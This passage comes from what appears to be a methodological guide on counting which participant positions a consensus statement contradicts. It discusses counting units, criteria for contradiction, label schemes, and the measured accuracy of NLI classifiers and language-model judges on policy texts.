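Merging duplicates gives the prolific writer more influence, because the four people who agree have their claims merged into one while the writer's eight narrower claims all remain. The choice of unit can also change which of two statements excludes more. If the prolific writer is left out, a statement against any teaching of politics in schools would contradict three distinct claims, each by a different person. It would exclude less than the statement on the voting age if the analyst counts claims as written (three against four), but more if the analyst counts distinct claims (three against one).

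Counting participants limits the influence of any one person, though people who write a lot are still more likely to have at least one claim excluded. Giving each person the same total weight, divided among their claims, avoids this. Counting clusters is the least sensitive to how much anybody writes, but a position held by one person then counts as much as one held by a hundred. The result also depends on how the analyst forms the clusters. Grouping claims by topic may put "keep the age at 18" and "lower it to 16" in the same cluster, so the analyst should group them by what they propose.

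These differences matter because participation in real consultations is very uneven. In *Detecting Obstacles to Collaboration in an Online Participatory Democracy Platform*, Aboucaya, Angarita and Issarny (2022) studied the République Numérique consultation, which ran for about three weeks in 2015. It had 21,464 users but only 692 proposals, so at least 96% of users wrote none. Non-profit organisations made up 1.8% of users and wrote 15.9% of the proposals. Sections lower on the web page tended to receive fewer proposals. A pool made from the proposals would therefore over-represent organisations and the topics at the top of the page. Most users took part by voting on other people's proposals, which could show how much support each position had but could not add positions that nobody wrote.

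Distinct claims are the natural unit for counting how many different positions a statement rules out, but participants should be the unit for counting how many people wrote something the statement contradicts. An analyst can report both counts if the pool records who wrote each claim, but should decide which is the main result before labelling any pairs.

### Reference positions

A definite statement can score zero on any of these units, and reference positions can help distinguish it from an empty one. They are worth adding when a statement scores zero or makes a recommendation on a subject the pool does not cover.

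In a group where everyone supports lowering the voting age, the definite statement, the vague one about listening to the young, and the one about opening polling stations from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. all have an exclusion count of zero. The analyst then adds four reference positions: the age should stay at 18 for all elections, 16-year-olds should vote in local elections only, polling stations should open at 8 a.m., and polling stations should close at 9 p.m. The definite statement contradicts the first two and the polling station statement contradicts the last two, but the vague statement still contradicts none.

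Whoever writes the reference positions strongly influences these numbers. Adding four more, that the voting age should be 17, 19, 20 or 21, would raise the definite statement's score from two out of four to six out of eight, even though the statement hasn't changed. The writer also decides which alternatives are reasonable, and may overlook those that are unfamiliar or that they dislike. They can write positions that the statement is bound to contradict if they have read it, but may not think of polling stations if they haven't.

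A workable compromise is to take the subjects from all the draft statements together and the alternatives from outside sources, such as current law, party manifestos and earlier consultations. Asking people with opposing views to contribute would also help. Results for these reference positions should stay separate from the exclusion rate, which describes conflicts with what participants wrote. If a statement with an exclusion rate of zero contradicts a reference position, it isn't empty, but the contradiction doesn't resolve any disagreement within the group.

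The analyst should add reference positions only after participants have finished writing, because people respond to what organisers show them. In the République Numérique consultation, the government contributed 30 proposals from its own bill, and the website pinned them to the top of each section. For every type of reply, the median government proposal received at least as many as three-quarters of the proposals in its category. Aboucaya and colleagues attribute this to the pinning, though they note that the government's name on the proposals may also have attracted replies.

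## Deciding what counts as a contradiction

Most examples so far have been clear cases, such as a call to lower the voting age to 16 for every election and a call to keep it at 18. Real pools contain many pairs that are harder to label. Suppose one text calls for a new library and another calls for a new swimming pool. Neither text rules out the other, but the council can afford only one of the two projects. Whether this pair counts as a contradiction depends on the definition.

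### Truth, action and impression

Under the strictest definition, the truth criterion, two texts contradict each other if they cannot both be true, though both may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "He is happy" and "He is sad", which cannot both be true but are both false if the man is neither. Similarly, someone who wants a voting age of 17 rejects both 16 and 18.

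In *Finding contradictions in text*, the linguist Marie-Catherine de Marneffe counts two texts as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. This relaxes the strict logical criterion, which requires that there be no possible world where both are true, because that criterion misses pairs that most readers would call contradictory. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true if each sold the other a boat, but readers tend to take them as conflicting accounts of the same sale.

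This looser version has become conventional in research on language models, and it can count two statements as contradictory even when both could easily be true. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) gives the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. Both can be true if she buys it for her colleagues. The team asked 13 language models to reconcile 195 pairs of sentences that a judge model had labelled as contradictions. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded with about 62% of the pairs. To count as a success, an explanation had to make the same judge model change its label to entailment, and the judge model had to find no conflict between the explanation and the first sentence. The team deliberately used a dataset of contentious pairs, so the share would probably be lower for clearer contradictions.

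The strict version is better for the exclusion test because the looser one can give a stronger statement a lower count. Suppose a statement calls for a new road into the city centre, and a position calls for fewer cars there. A reader might think the two are very unlikely to both be right and label them a contradiction. If the drafter changes the statement to call for a new road for buses and bicycles only, the conflict disappears. But the new statement entails the old one, so by the earlier proof it should exclude at least as many positions. The proof works only if "contradicts" means that no possible case makes both texts true.

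Under the action criterion, two texts contradict each other if the responsible body cannot carry out what both recommend. The judge may use facts from outside the texts, such as the budget, the law and the time available. Recommendations to build the library and the swimming pool therefore contradict each other if there is money for only one. Judges who assume different budgets may disagree, so the analyst should write down the facts they may use. The criterion applies only to recommendations, so two texts that only describe the world cannot contradict each other under it.

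The impression criterion is the loosest. Under it, one text contradicts another if it undermines the impression that the other gives. It comes from *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026), a study of companies' privacy policies that contradict themselves. A policy might promise not to sell personal information but state elsewhere that the company discloses customers' identifiers to advertising partners. Both sentences can be true if the company receives no payment that would legally make the disclosure a sale. Brackin still counts them as a contradiction if the disclosure violates what a reasonable consumer would expect after reading the promise. He bases this on a US Federal Trade Commission doctrine that a technically true statement can mislead through its overall impression.

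The table applies the three criteria to invented pairs. In the third row, the council can afford only one of the two buildings.

| Statement | Position | Truth | Action | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for every election. | The voting age should stay at 18 for all elections. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parliament must lower the voting age to 16. | Parliament may leave the voting age at 18. | Yes | No | Yes |
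| The council should build a library next year. | The council should build a swimming pool next year. | No | Yes | No |
| Young people deserve a say in the decisions that shape their future. | The voting age should stay at 18 for all elections. | No | No | Yes |

The criteria run from strict to loose in how much the judge has to add to the texts. The judge uses only the meaning of the words for truth, outside facts for action, and a reader's expectations for impression. But some contradictions under a stricter criterion don't count as contradictions under a looser one. In the second row, the position only permits Parliament to leave the age alone. Parliament can lower the age without going against that permission, so there is no conflict under the action criterion.

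The last row shows why the impression criterion is unsuitable for counting exclusions. The sentence about young people might lead readers to expect votes at 16, but counting the pair as an exclusion would credit a vague statement with a commitment it does not make. The impression criterion is more useful for judging whether some signatories will later feel misled.

The strict truth criterion is therefore the best default. If the organisers want to know which proposals a statement would block in practice, they can add a second count under the action criterion.

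### Types of contradiction

Contradictions also differ in what a judge has to notice. *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*, by de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, divides them into seven types. Antonyms, negations and mismatched numbers or dates are often visible in the wording. The other four types require a closer understanding of the sentences. The examples in the table are invented, and each pair is a contradiction under the truth criterion.

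| Type | Statement | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Parliament should widen the right to vote. | Parliament should narrow the right to vote. |
| Negation | Voting should be compulsory. | Voting should not be compulsory. |
| Number or date | The voting age should be 16. | The voting age should be 17. |
| Factive or modal | Ministers failed to consult schools. | Ministers consulted schools. |
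| Structure | Local elections should come before the general election. | The general election should come before local elections. |
| Lexical | Parliament should scrap identity checks at polling stations. | Parliament should tighten identity checks at polling stations. |
| World knowledge | Parliament should leave the voting age as it is. | Sixteen-year-olds should vote in general elections. |

The structural pair uses the same words in different roles. In the lexical pair, "scrap" and "tighten" conflict because nobody can tighten checks that no longer exist, though the words are not dictionary opposites. The last pair conflicts only if the current voting age is above 16, and neither text includes the current age.

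More than half of the 131 contradictions that de Marneffe and colleagues collected from real texts belonged to the surface types. These were mostly conflicts between factual reports, so the proportions may differ for policy opinions. Other researchers have adapted the list to their own material. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a benchmark of political inconsistencies, leaves out the structural type because it does not fit any single category in its scheme. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, use six types for legal and company documents, including conflicts over procedure (submitting a form through one office or another) and over which body issued a rule.

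An analyst can use the types as a checklist when choosing pairs to test a judge. If all the test pairs involve negation or numbers, a good result doesn't show that the judge can detect conflicts that depend on word meaning or background knowledge.

### Wording that can change the label

**"Must", "should" and "may".** In the table of criteria, "Parliament must lower the voting age" contradicts "Parliament may leave it at 18". If "must" becomes "should", the two are compatible on a common reading, since a person can think that Parliament ought to lower the age but is free not to. "May" can also express possibility instead of permission, so "Parliament may lower the voting age" could be a forecast, which is compatible with any view about what Parliament should do. "May not" can mean that something is forbidden or that it might not happen. De Marneffe and colleagues give a contradictory pair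 in which one text says that a court may award legal fees to the winning party and the other says that the winner may not recover them. The pair is contradictory only if "may not" is a prohibition.

Researchers treat differences in strength in different ways. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compares US and EU drug regulations, treats "shall" and "must" as equivalent but counts "shall" against "should" as a divergence. A company can satisfy both regulators by doing what one requires and the other recommends, so there is no conflict under the action criterion. The divergence label helps companies see where their obligations differ, but it would inflate a count of the positions a consensus statement rules out.

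**Conditions and exceptions.** An exception can reverse the label that the rest of a sentence suggests. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, call this negation by exception. In one of their examples, a clause forbids the recipient of confidential information from disclosing it to anyone "except its employees or partners". The first half appears to contradict the hypothesis that the recipient may share the information with employees, but the exception permits it.

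The team studied 607 non-disclosure agreements and tested each against 17 hypotheses. An exception within the same sentence or list item affected 12% of the contract-hypothesis pairs, and an exception elsewhere in the contract, sometimes pages away, affected 7%. Their best model, a fine-tuned version of BERT, averaged 84% accuracy across the entailment and contradiction labels without a same-sentence exception and 66% with one. It averaged 85% without an exception elsewhere in the contract and 45% with one. The model is old and some groups were small, so current systems may do much better. Consensus statements are also much shorter than contracts. But drafters often add exceptions to win over a minority, so the problem is likely to arise. For example, a call to lower the voting age for "every election except general elections" does not contradict the position that the age for general elections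 should stay at 18.

Conditional statements can also contradict each other. For policy texts, it makes more sense to count "If turnout falls, Parliament should make voting compulsory" and "If turnout falls, voting should stay voluntary" as a contradiction, because anyone who accepts both has no consistent plan if turnout falls, even though a very literal logician could call both true as long as it does not. If two texts' conditions can never occur together, the texts are compatible.

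**"Some" and "all".** "Some elections should be open to 16-year-olds" is compatible with "Every election should be open to 16-year-olds", although readers may take "some" to mean "not all". Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature, and Brackin uses the concept to explain how a qualified promise creates expectations. An implicature matters under the impression criterion but not under the truth criterion. "Only some elections" does contradict "every election", because "only" turns the suggestion into a claim. Sentences without such words are harder to judge. "Sixteen-year-olds should have the vote" probably allows for a few exceptions, so it need not contradict the position that 16-year-olds in prison should not vote.

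**Priorities.** "Housing should be the council's top priority" contradicts "Transport should be the council's top priority", because only one thing can come first. "The council should prioritise housing" and "The council should prioritise transport" are compatible under the truth criterion. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) includes statements generated from the opinions of 41 people about how to improve Bowling Green and Warren County. One statement recommends prioritising internet access, traffic, public transport, community life, education, public health and economic equality. Supporters of any of these can accept it. The county would have to choose between them only if it ran out of money, and the statement gives no budget or ranking that a judge could use to identify a conflict.

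Two positions that seem to contradict each other may be compatible if they use different measures or refer to different things. A council can follow both "Spending on schools should rise" and "Spending on schools should stay the same" if the first means the amount in pounds and the second means the amount after inflation. De Marneffe and colleagues' software found a contradiction between a report of 32% growth and a report of 12% growth at Nike, although the first figure was for profit and the second was for US orders. "The minimum age should be 16" and "The minimum age should be 21" are compatible if one is about voting and the other is about standing for Parliament.

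De Marneffe told annotators to assume that overlapping descriptions refer to the same event unless the details suggest otherwise. The equivalent for a deliberation is to assume that two texts answering the same question from the organisers are about the same measure. The analyst should record when a label depends on this assumption.

### The order of the two texts

Unlike entailment, contradiction under the truth criterion is symmetric. If no possible case makes both the statement and the position true, each contradicts the other.

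An NLI classifier may still give a different answer when its two inputs are swapped, perhaps partly because of its training data. For MultiNLI, a widely used dataset, researchers took premises from existing texts and paid people to write hypotheses to go with them, as Chan and colleagues describe. The two inputs therefore differ in style, and classifiers are known to exploit superficial patterns in such data. The hypotheses are usually short, so a long consensus statement used as the hypothesis is unlike most of the classifier's training examples.

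The statement should be the premise in the main run, because the question is what somebody who accepts the statement must also accept or reject. Running each pair in reverse then checks the result. If the classifier finds a contradiction in only one order, one of the two answers must be wrong, and a person should look at the pair. This check does not work for entailment or the impression criterion. Brackin always puts the promise before the practice, because he is looking for practices that undermine a promise.

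### Four labels and a judging instruction

The standard label "neutral" covers two situations that matter for the exclusion test. A statement may address a disputed question without settling it, or it may not address the question at all. Splitting the label gives a set of four:

- **Excludes:** nobody can consistently accept both the statement and the position.
- **Affirms:** anyone who accepts the statement must also accept the position.
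- **Compatible:** the statement addresses the question that the position answers, but leaves people free to accept or reject the position.
- **Silent:** the statement does not address that question.

In the benchmark of drug regulations, a classifier without a separate label for silence was poor at identifying it. For each of 101 pairs, Wu and colleagues recorded whether the two regulators agreed, whether they diverged, or whether one was silent on a point the other regulated. A company needs to know when a regulator is silent because it then has to work out its obligations for itself. The team scored two judges on the 21 silent pairs using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses true cases or raises false alarms. An NLI classifier, whose single neutral label covers both silence and other non-conflicts, scored 0.025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general language model with a definition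 of silence in its prompt, scored 0.778.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels and argue that a stronger classifier would not close it without further training. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the classifier was also a far smaller model, but it shows that a judge with an explicit definition can recognise silence fairly well. Silence is also easier to check in a consensus statement, because a judge can read the whole statement in a minute. The team had to search all of a regulator's guidance before concluding that the regulator was silent.

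The new labels separate the vague statement about listening to young people from the one about polling stations, which the standard labels could not do. On the earlier pool of five positions, the results are:

| Statement | Excludes | Affirms | Compatible | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Definite | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Polling stations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The vague statement mentions changes to the voting age, so it is compatible with the three positions on that subject. The polling station statement is silent on every position in the pool. Many "compatible" labels on a disputed question therefore suggest that a statement does not settle the dispute, and many "silent" labels suggest that it is about something else.

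The following instruction applies the truth criterion and can go to a person or a language model, together with the four definitions:

> Read the whole statement, including its conditions and exceptions, then read the position. Assume that both concern the same place, time and measure unless the wording shows otherwise. Ignore whether the author of the position would like the statement. If a reasonable reading allows someone to accept both, do not choose "excludes". Choose one label, and if it is "excludes", quote the conflicting words from each text.

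The request for a quotation follows de Marneffe's guidelines, which require annotators to be able to state a clear basis for any contradiction. To use the action criterion instead, the analyst can redefine "excludes" as "the responsible body could not carry out both" and add a list of facts about the budget and the law.

### Are we living in a golden age of democracy?

We can try the labels on five people's opinions that Blair and Larson took from the Habermas Machine data, on whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Two participants said no. One thought the golden age was long gone and called for proportional representation, and the other described a manipulated system. Two said yes, one because democracy is more widespread than ever. The fifth said only that most Western countries are living through comparatively decent times.

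The appendix sets five statements beside these opinions. One is from the original Habermas Machine, and another is from a version that uses prompts instead of a specially trained model. A third, "Best of N", is the best of four drafts. The remaining two come from Blair and Larson's methods, which build a statement a few words at a time. At each step, a language model estimates how well each possible continuation matches each participant's opinion, and the search favours continuations with the highest estimate for the participant they match least. Finite lookahead looks a few steps ahead before choosing each word, while beam search keeps several partial drafts at once.

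The author, not Blair and Larson, assigned the labels in the table, using the truth criterion to compare each statement with each participant's answer to the question. The last two columns give the number of exclusions under the truth and action criteria.

| Statement | 1: No | 2: Yes, compared with the past | 3: Yes | 4: No | 5: Decent times in most of the West | Truth | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
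| Beam search | Affirms | Excludes | Excludes | Affirms | Compatible | 2 | 0 |
| Finite lookahead | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | 0 | 0 |
| Best of N | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Affirms | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | 0 | 0 |
| Original Habermas Machine | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | 0 | 0 |

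The beam search statement begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", which contradicts the two participants who said yes. The prompted Habermas Machine's statement calls the idea of a golden age "complex and contentious", which all five could accept. One of the beam search statement's exclusions is debatable, because the second participant said yes "compared to previous ages" and the statement might be using a higher standard than the past. But a golden age is by definition better than other ages, so the label here is "excludes". A judge who accepted the different baseline would count one exclusion instead of two.

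The choice of criterion matters most for the original Habermas Machine's statement, which describes democracy as in danger worldwide and the Western world as having poor democratic values. Under a strict criterion, the statement excludes nobody, because a golden age can be in danger. Under the impression criterion, it would probably exclude both participants who said yes, as many as the beam search statement excludes, even though it never answers the question.

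Under the action criterion, none of the 25 pairs conflicts. The organisers asked for an assessment, and the only specific reform in the five opinions is the first participant's call for proportional representation. Some of the statements call for reform in general terms, but none rules that proposal out. The zeros in the last column therefore result from the question the group discussed and are not a good reason to call the beam search statement empty.

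Beam search also did best on Blair and Larson's own measure, which is based on how improbable a statement is under a language model prompted with a participant's opinion. They score each statement by its worst result among the five participants, and lower is better. Over three runs on this question, beam search averaged 3.2, compared with 10.6 for the prompted Habermas Machine. The statement in the appendix comes from the first of those runs and contradicts two of the five opinions the method was meant to match.

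## How well models detect contradictions in policy language

A person can label 25 pairs by hand in an afternoon, but several hundred positions and a handful of draft statements produce thousands of pairs, so most analysts will want a model to do at least part of the labelling. The evidence on models' accuracy comes from police rules, privacy policies, drug regulations and political texts, so error rates may differ for consensus statements.

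### From two texts to a label

An NLI classifier reads the premise and the hypothesis as one input, with a marker between them. It calculates a score for each of the three labels, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If c, n and t are the scores for contradiction, neutral and entailment, then

P(contradiction) = exp(c) / [exp(c) + exp(n) + exp(t)]

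Hypothetical scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The analyst can then take the most probable label or set a threshold. In his study of privacy policies, Brackin flagged a pair if the probability of contradiction was at least 0.5. The two rules can disagree, for example when contradiction has a probability of 0.45 and the other labels have 0.35 and 0.20. Contradiction is then the most probable label but falls below the threshold.

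A high probability doesn't mean the label is likely to be right. One of Brackin's pairs scored 0.9997 for contradiction. In one sentence, the games company Roblox promised not to share video data, and in the other it said that it shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. Three LLM judges all rejected the pair because the sentences are about different data.

An LLM judge follows a written prompt and writes out a label, with reasons or quotations if requested. It can therefore use the four labels and the judging instruction from the previous section unchanged, whereas an NLI classifier can only give the labels it learned in training. *Political DEBATE* (Burnham, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) presents two classifiers for political texts and advises users to keep each hypothesis short and simple. Positions such as "until schools teach politics properly, the voting age for general elections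 should stay at 18" do not fit that advice.

Classifiers are much smaller than generative models. The two from Burnham and colleagues have 86 million and 304 million parameters (the numbers a model learns) and can run on a laptop. The smallest generative models that could label texts accurately without extra training had 7 to 8 billion. In *Stance Detection*, Burnham (2023) rates classifiers as cheap and highly reproducible, and generative models as expensive and hard to reproduce. Results from models that a company hosts are still hard to reproduce, because the company can change or withdraw the models.

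Cost now matters much less. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, labelled pairs with the language model Llama 3.3 70B for about three cents per thousand pairs. Their most elaborate system cost $6.47 per thousand. Wu and colleagues spent about ten cents running Claude Haiku 4.5 on 101 pairs of drug regulations, or roughly a dollar per thousand.

### Judging a pair that someone else has found

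Baker and colleagues built their system to find conflicts within the written policies of a US police department. They define a conflict as a pair of sections that officers cannot both satisfy, such as one requiring two hours of refresher training a year and another requiring four. This definition resembles the action criterion more than the truth criterion. The other labels are redundancy (the same requirement twice), similarity (related but compatible requirements) and different (no relevant connection).

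The team's benchmark has 302 pairs from about 84 documents. Of these pairs, 26 conflict, 57 are redundant, 44 are similar and 175 are different. The table shows the share of conflicts that each judge caught, first when it received the pair and then when it had to find the pair in the department's documents.

| Judge | Given the pair | Had to find the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B with a four-line prompt | 0.885 | Not tested |
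| Screen-Confirm (Claude Haiku, then Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.885 | 0.615 |
| Retrieve-Judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a long prompt) | 0.731 | 0.418 (estimate) |
| DeBERTa, an off-the-shelf NLI classifier | 0.654 | Not tested |

Llama caught 23 of the 26 conflicts, a rate of 0.885, and DeBERTa caught 17. With so few conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's rate is wide, from 0.71 to 0.96. The same formula gives about 0.46 to 0.81 for DeBERTa, so the two intervals overlap.

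The DeBERTa result is also weak evidence of how well a classifier would do in the exclusion test. Baker and colleagues joined the two sections into one text and asked the classifier which of four sentences fitted best, such as "These two policy statements are in conflict," rather than giving it one section as the premise and the other as the hypothesis. The classifier mislabelled 100 of the 101 redundant or similar pairs, but the paper does not report how many of those it called conflicts. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a model that called every pair a conflict would catch all 26 conflicting pairs.

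According to the paper's appendix, Screen-Confirm flagged 57 pairs as conflicts; 23 were real and 34 were false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged pairs that were real conflicts, was 0.404. Baker and colleagues add that if conflicts were ten times rarer, precision would fall to about 0.06, because the system would raise the same 34 false alarms but catch only about two real conflicts.

The false-alarm rate is more useful for an exclusion count, and it was 12% (34 of the 276 pairs without a conflict). If a judge with this rate compared a vague statement with 100 positions that the statement does not exclude, the judge would report about 12 exclusions. An uncorrected count would therefore make the vague statement look fairly committed, but an analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this.

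Retrieve-Judge had similar trouble. Most of the conflicts it flagged were false in every configuration for which the team reports precision. Its precision on conflicts was 0.444, and it fell to 0.304 when the prompt required the model to reason through a fixed procedure before choosing a label. With Llama as the judge and a prompt written for that model, precision was about 0.49. The team doesn't report precision for the simple Llama prompt that did well in the table.

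Two newer models caught fewer conflicts than Sonnet 4.5 when the team used them in the final step of Screen-Confirm. The share caught fell from 0.885 with Sonnet 4.5 to 0.692 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.423 with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was slightly better at recognising unrelated pairs, so it may simply have applied a stricter standard. The team had also tuned the prompts for Sonnet 4.5. An analyst who changes the model should test the new one on pairs with known labels before comparing its counts with earlier ones.

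The benchmark's labels are semi-automatic. Claude Haiku extracted claims from the documents, and a program paired those that shared terms. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the pairs, and a Claude Opus model challenged each label. People checked only the disputed labels, so they would have missed any mistake that both models made. No specialists in police policy labelled this set, and the team reports no measure of agreement between human annotators. The team also improved its prompts on the same 302 pairs, so it warns that the results are probably too favourable.

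The drug-regulation benchmark from Wu and colleagues offers a second comparison, in which the judges were given the pairs to compare. On the 38 pairs where the US and EU regulators diverged, an NLI classifier scored 0.383 on F1, the combined measure of misses and false alarms, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.805. A simple program that compared wording, negations and numbers scored 0.466, so the classifier may have added nothing to word matching. However, the classifier was a small, older model (DistilBERT), and the divergence label includes differences in strength, such as "shall" against "should", which NLI classifiers do not learn to treat as contradictions.

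### Conflicts that never reach the judge

A police reviewer does not know in advance which sections to compare. When Baker and colleagues measured costs, they had indexed 78 documents containing 19,646 sections, or about 193 million possible pairs. Retrieve-Judge makes the task manageable by representing each passage's meaning as a list of numbers and sending only the most similar passages to the language model.

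This step misses many conflicts. In the 14 conflicts where the team could measure this, the conflicting passage was among the ten nearest only 57% of the time. Multiplying this by the 73% of conflicts that the judge detects gives the estimate of 0.418 in the table. Passages that merely discuss the same topic often rank higher than the one with the conflicting detail. For example, one rule forbids narcotics officers to wear uniform off duty, and another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs. These rules conflict but share little wording, and neither is among the 20 passages nearest to the other.

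Screen-Confirm uses two language models rather than relying on similarity. Claude Haiku compares every section of one document with a list of the requirements in another, and Sonnet 4.5 then checks the pairs that Haiku flags. The system found only 16 of the 26 conflicts, because Haiku missed six and Sonnet rejected four. The length of the list was part of the problem. The system found 12 conflicts when Haiku read about 6,000 requirements at a time and 17 when it read about 1,500, although a later change to the prompt reduced the number to 16.

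The exclusion test can avoid these losses because the analyst already knows to compare the statement with every position in the pool. The losses return if the analyst saves money by comparing only the positions most similar to the statement, or pastes the whole pool into one prompt and asks which positions conflict with the statement. Giving the judge one pair at a time is safer.

### A classifier as the first filter

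Brackin's pipeline uses an NLI classifier as a filter, then uses a panel of three language models to reach a verdict. Experts have never checked the panel's verdicts, so nobody knows how many are right. The study is a single-author preprint, and Brackin founded a company that develops related technology.

He applied the pipeline to 123 companies' privacy policies from 2026 and 115 from 2015. Language models first rewrote each policy as short statements and sorted them into commitments and practices. The pipeline paired each company's commitments with its practices, then removed most pairs in several steps.

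| Pairs remaining | 2026 policies | 2015 policies |
|---|---|---|
| All commitment–practice pairs | 95,585 | 65,021 |
| After filtering by category and source passage | 53,797 | 41,243 |
| After filtering by who acts, what they do and under what conditions | 15,112 | Not applied |
| After removing pairs with dissimilar wording | 3,965 | 9,877 |
| Flagged by the NLI classifier | 704 | 1,781 |
| Sent to the panel | 293 | 663 |
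| Confirmed by at least two of the three judges | 32 | 79 |

The 293 pairs include 30 left over from an earlier run. Without them, the panel judged 263 pairs and confirmed 25.

The classifier had flagged every pair the panel received as a contradiction, but the panel rejected almost nine in ten of them. All three judges rejected 562 pairs that the classifier had scored above 0.95. In one of these pairs, American Airlines promised to keep personal information only as long as reasonably necessary, and also described shredding or burning paper documents. One sentence is about how long the airline keeps records and the other is about how it destroys them, so they do not conflict. If the panel is roughly right, most of the classifier's flags are false alarms.

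In a pilot with longer passages, the classifier also missed most of the pairs that the panel confirmed. It scored 112 of the 126 confirmed pairs below its threshold, many at exactly zero, so a low score is not a safe reason to discard a pair.

However, the panel may have been too strict. One person reviewed 71 of the pairs that the classifier flagged in the pilot and considered 45 genuine contradictions, whereas the panel rejected 57 of the 71. Because there was only one reviewer, the comparison can't show who was right.

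Seven months later, Brackin repeated the whole process with DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 as the new judges. He also changed two of the three models that extracted the statements. For the 2026 policies, the share of companies with at least one confirmed contradiction rose only slightly, from 12.2% to 13.0% under the original rules. The individual findings were less stable, as only eight of the 12 companies whose contradictions did not depend on the leftover pairs had one confirmed again. Contradictions about sharing data with third parties fell from 56% of the total to 43%, though the 43% also includes pairs that the original rules would have filtered out.

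The second run also tested the similarity filter, because the panel judged every pair that the classifier flagged. For the 2015 policies, the panel confirmed 12.8% of the flagged pairs below the original similarity cut-off and 13.7% of those above it. Most of the confirmed contradictions (63%) were below the cut-off, so the first run could not have found contradictions like these.

The judges applied very different standards. In the first run, the Google model labeled 6.5% of the pairs from 2026 as contradictions, while the OpenAI model labeled 16.4% of the same pairs that way. If the Google model judged one draft statement and the OpenAI model judged a rival draft, the rival could score two and a half times as high even if both drafts excluded the same positions. All the drafts in a comparison should therefore go to the same judge with the same prompt.

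### Older privacy tools compared with language models

Before language models became common, researchers built specialised programs to find contradictions in privacy policies. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, ran two of them, PolicyLint and PoliGraph, on the policies of ten popular apps. Neither found a real contradiction. PolicyLint reported five false ones, all in the same policy, and PoliGraph, which rechecks PolicyLint's results, removed all five.

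The team gave the same policies to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, once with a short prompt and once with a longer prompt that defined a contradiction. Together the models found 18 contradictions that two of the researchers accepted as real, but most of what they flagged was wrong. With the short prompt, GPT-5.2 flagged 44 pairs, of which about four were real (9.1% precision). With the definition, it flagged 19, of which about five were real. The definition also raised Gemini's precision from 17.1% to 25.0%.

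One false alarm from the short prompt involved WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the service provider for EU users and a US company as the contact for privacy questions. These are different roles, so the two statements don't conflict.

Only three of the 18 contradictions were found by more than one combination of model and prompt. The models had to search whole policies, so part of this variation may come from which pairs of statements they found rather than how they judged them. It still suggests that a single run can miss many contradictions. Aryal and colleagues had no complete list of the contradictions in the ten policies, so they could not calculate what share the models found.

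### Why a good stance classifier may be a poor judge of exclusion

Political scientists often want to know whether a text supports a candidate or policy, a task called stance detection. Burnham and colleagues built their classifiers for this and related tasks, such as identifying a text's topic. They trained and tested the classifiers on PolNLI, a dataset of 201,691 political documents paired with hypotheses such as "The author of this text supports..." followed by a policy or politician. At stance detection, the classifiers did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading language model in 2024.

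PolNLI has only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". It merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into the second label because not all of its source datasets distinguished them. Suppose the hypothesis is "The author supports a voting age of 16." A text that calls for a voting age of 18 and a text about the opening hours of polling stations both get the label "not entailment". A classifier could therefore score perfectly on PolNLI without being able to distinguish contradictory texts from neutral ones, which an exclusion count requires.

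A statement contradicts a position exactly when it entails the position's negation, so the analyst may be able to get around this by testing for entailment of the negation. For example, the analyst could ask whether the statement entails "It is not the case that the voting age should stay at 18 for all elections." The negation must apply to the whole position. "16-year-olds should not vote in local elections" does not negate "16-year-olds should vote in local elections only", since somebody who wants them to vote in every election rejects both. The PolNLI results do not show how well classifiers handle negated hypotheses like these.

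Stance detection is also more speculative. Burnham defines it as identifying what a human reader would infer that a text supports, even if the text doesn't strictly imply it. A reader may reasonably infer that somebody who writes "Most sixteen-year-olds know too little about politics" opposes giving them the vote. A good stance classifier should make the same inference, but counting this inferred opposition as a contradiction would produce a false exclusion.

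The PolNLI test set may also be easier to classify than real opinions. To improve the labels, the team had GPT-4 and GPT-4o relabel every document and removed those whose new label differed from the original. This probably removed mistakes, but it would also have removed ambiguous texts.

NLI classifiers also perform worse when a text leaves out context. Burnham tested different types of model on texts about Donald Trump, some of which did not mention him by name. The NLI classifier's performance fell the most on the texts that did not name him, because it relies on a straightforward reading of the text and has little information about the circumstances. It could also do worse on contradictions that depend on background facts, such as the current voting age. An LLM judge can receive such facts in its prompt.

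### Shortcuts that lead to wrong labels

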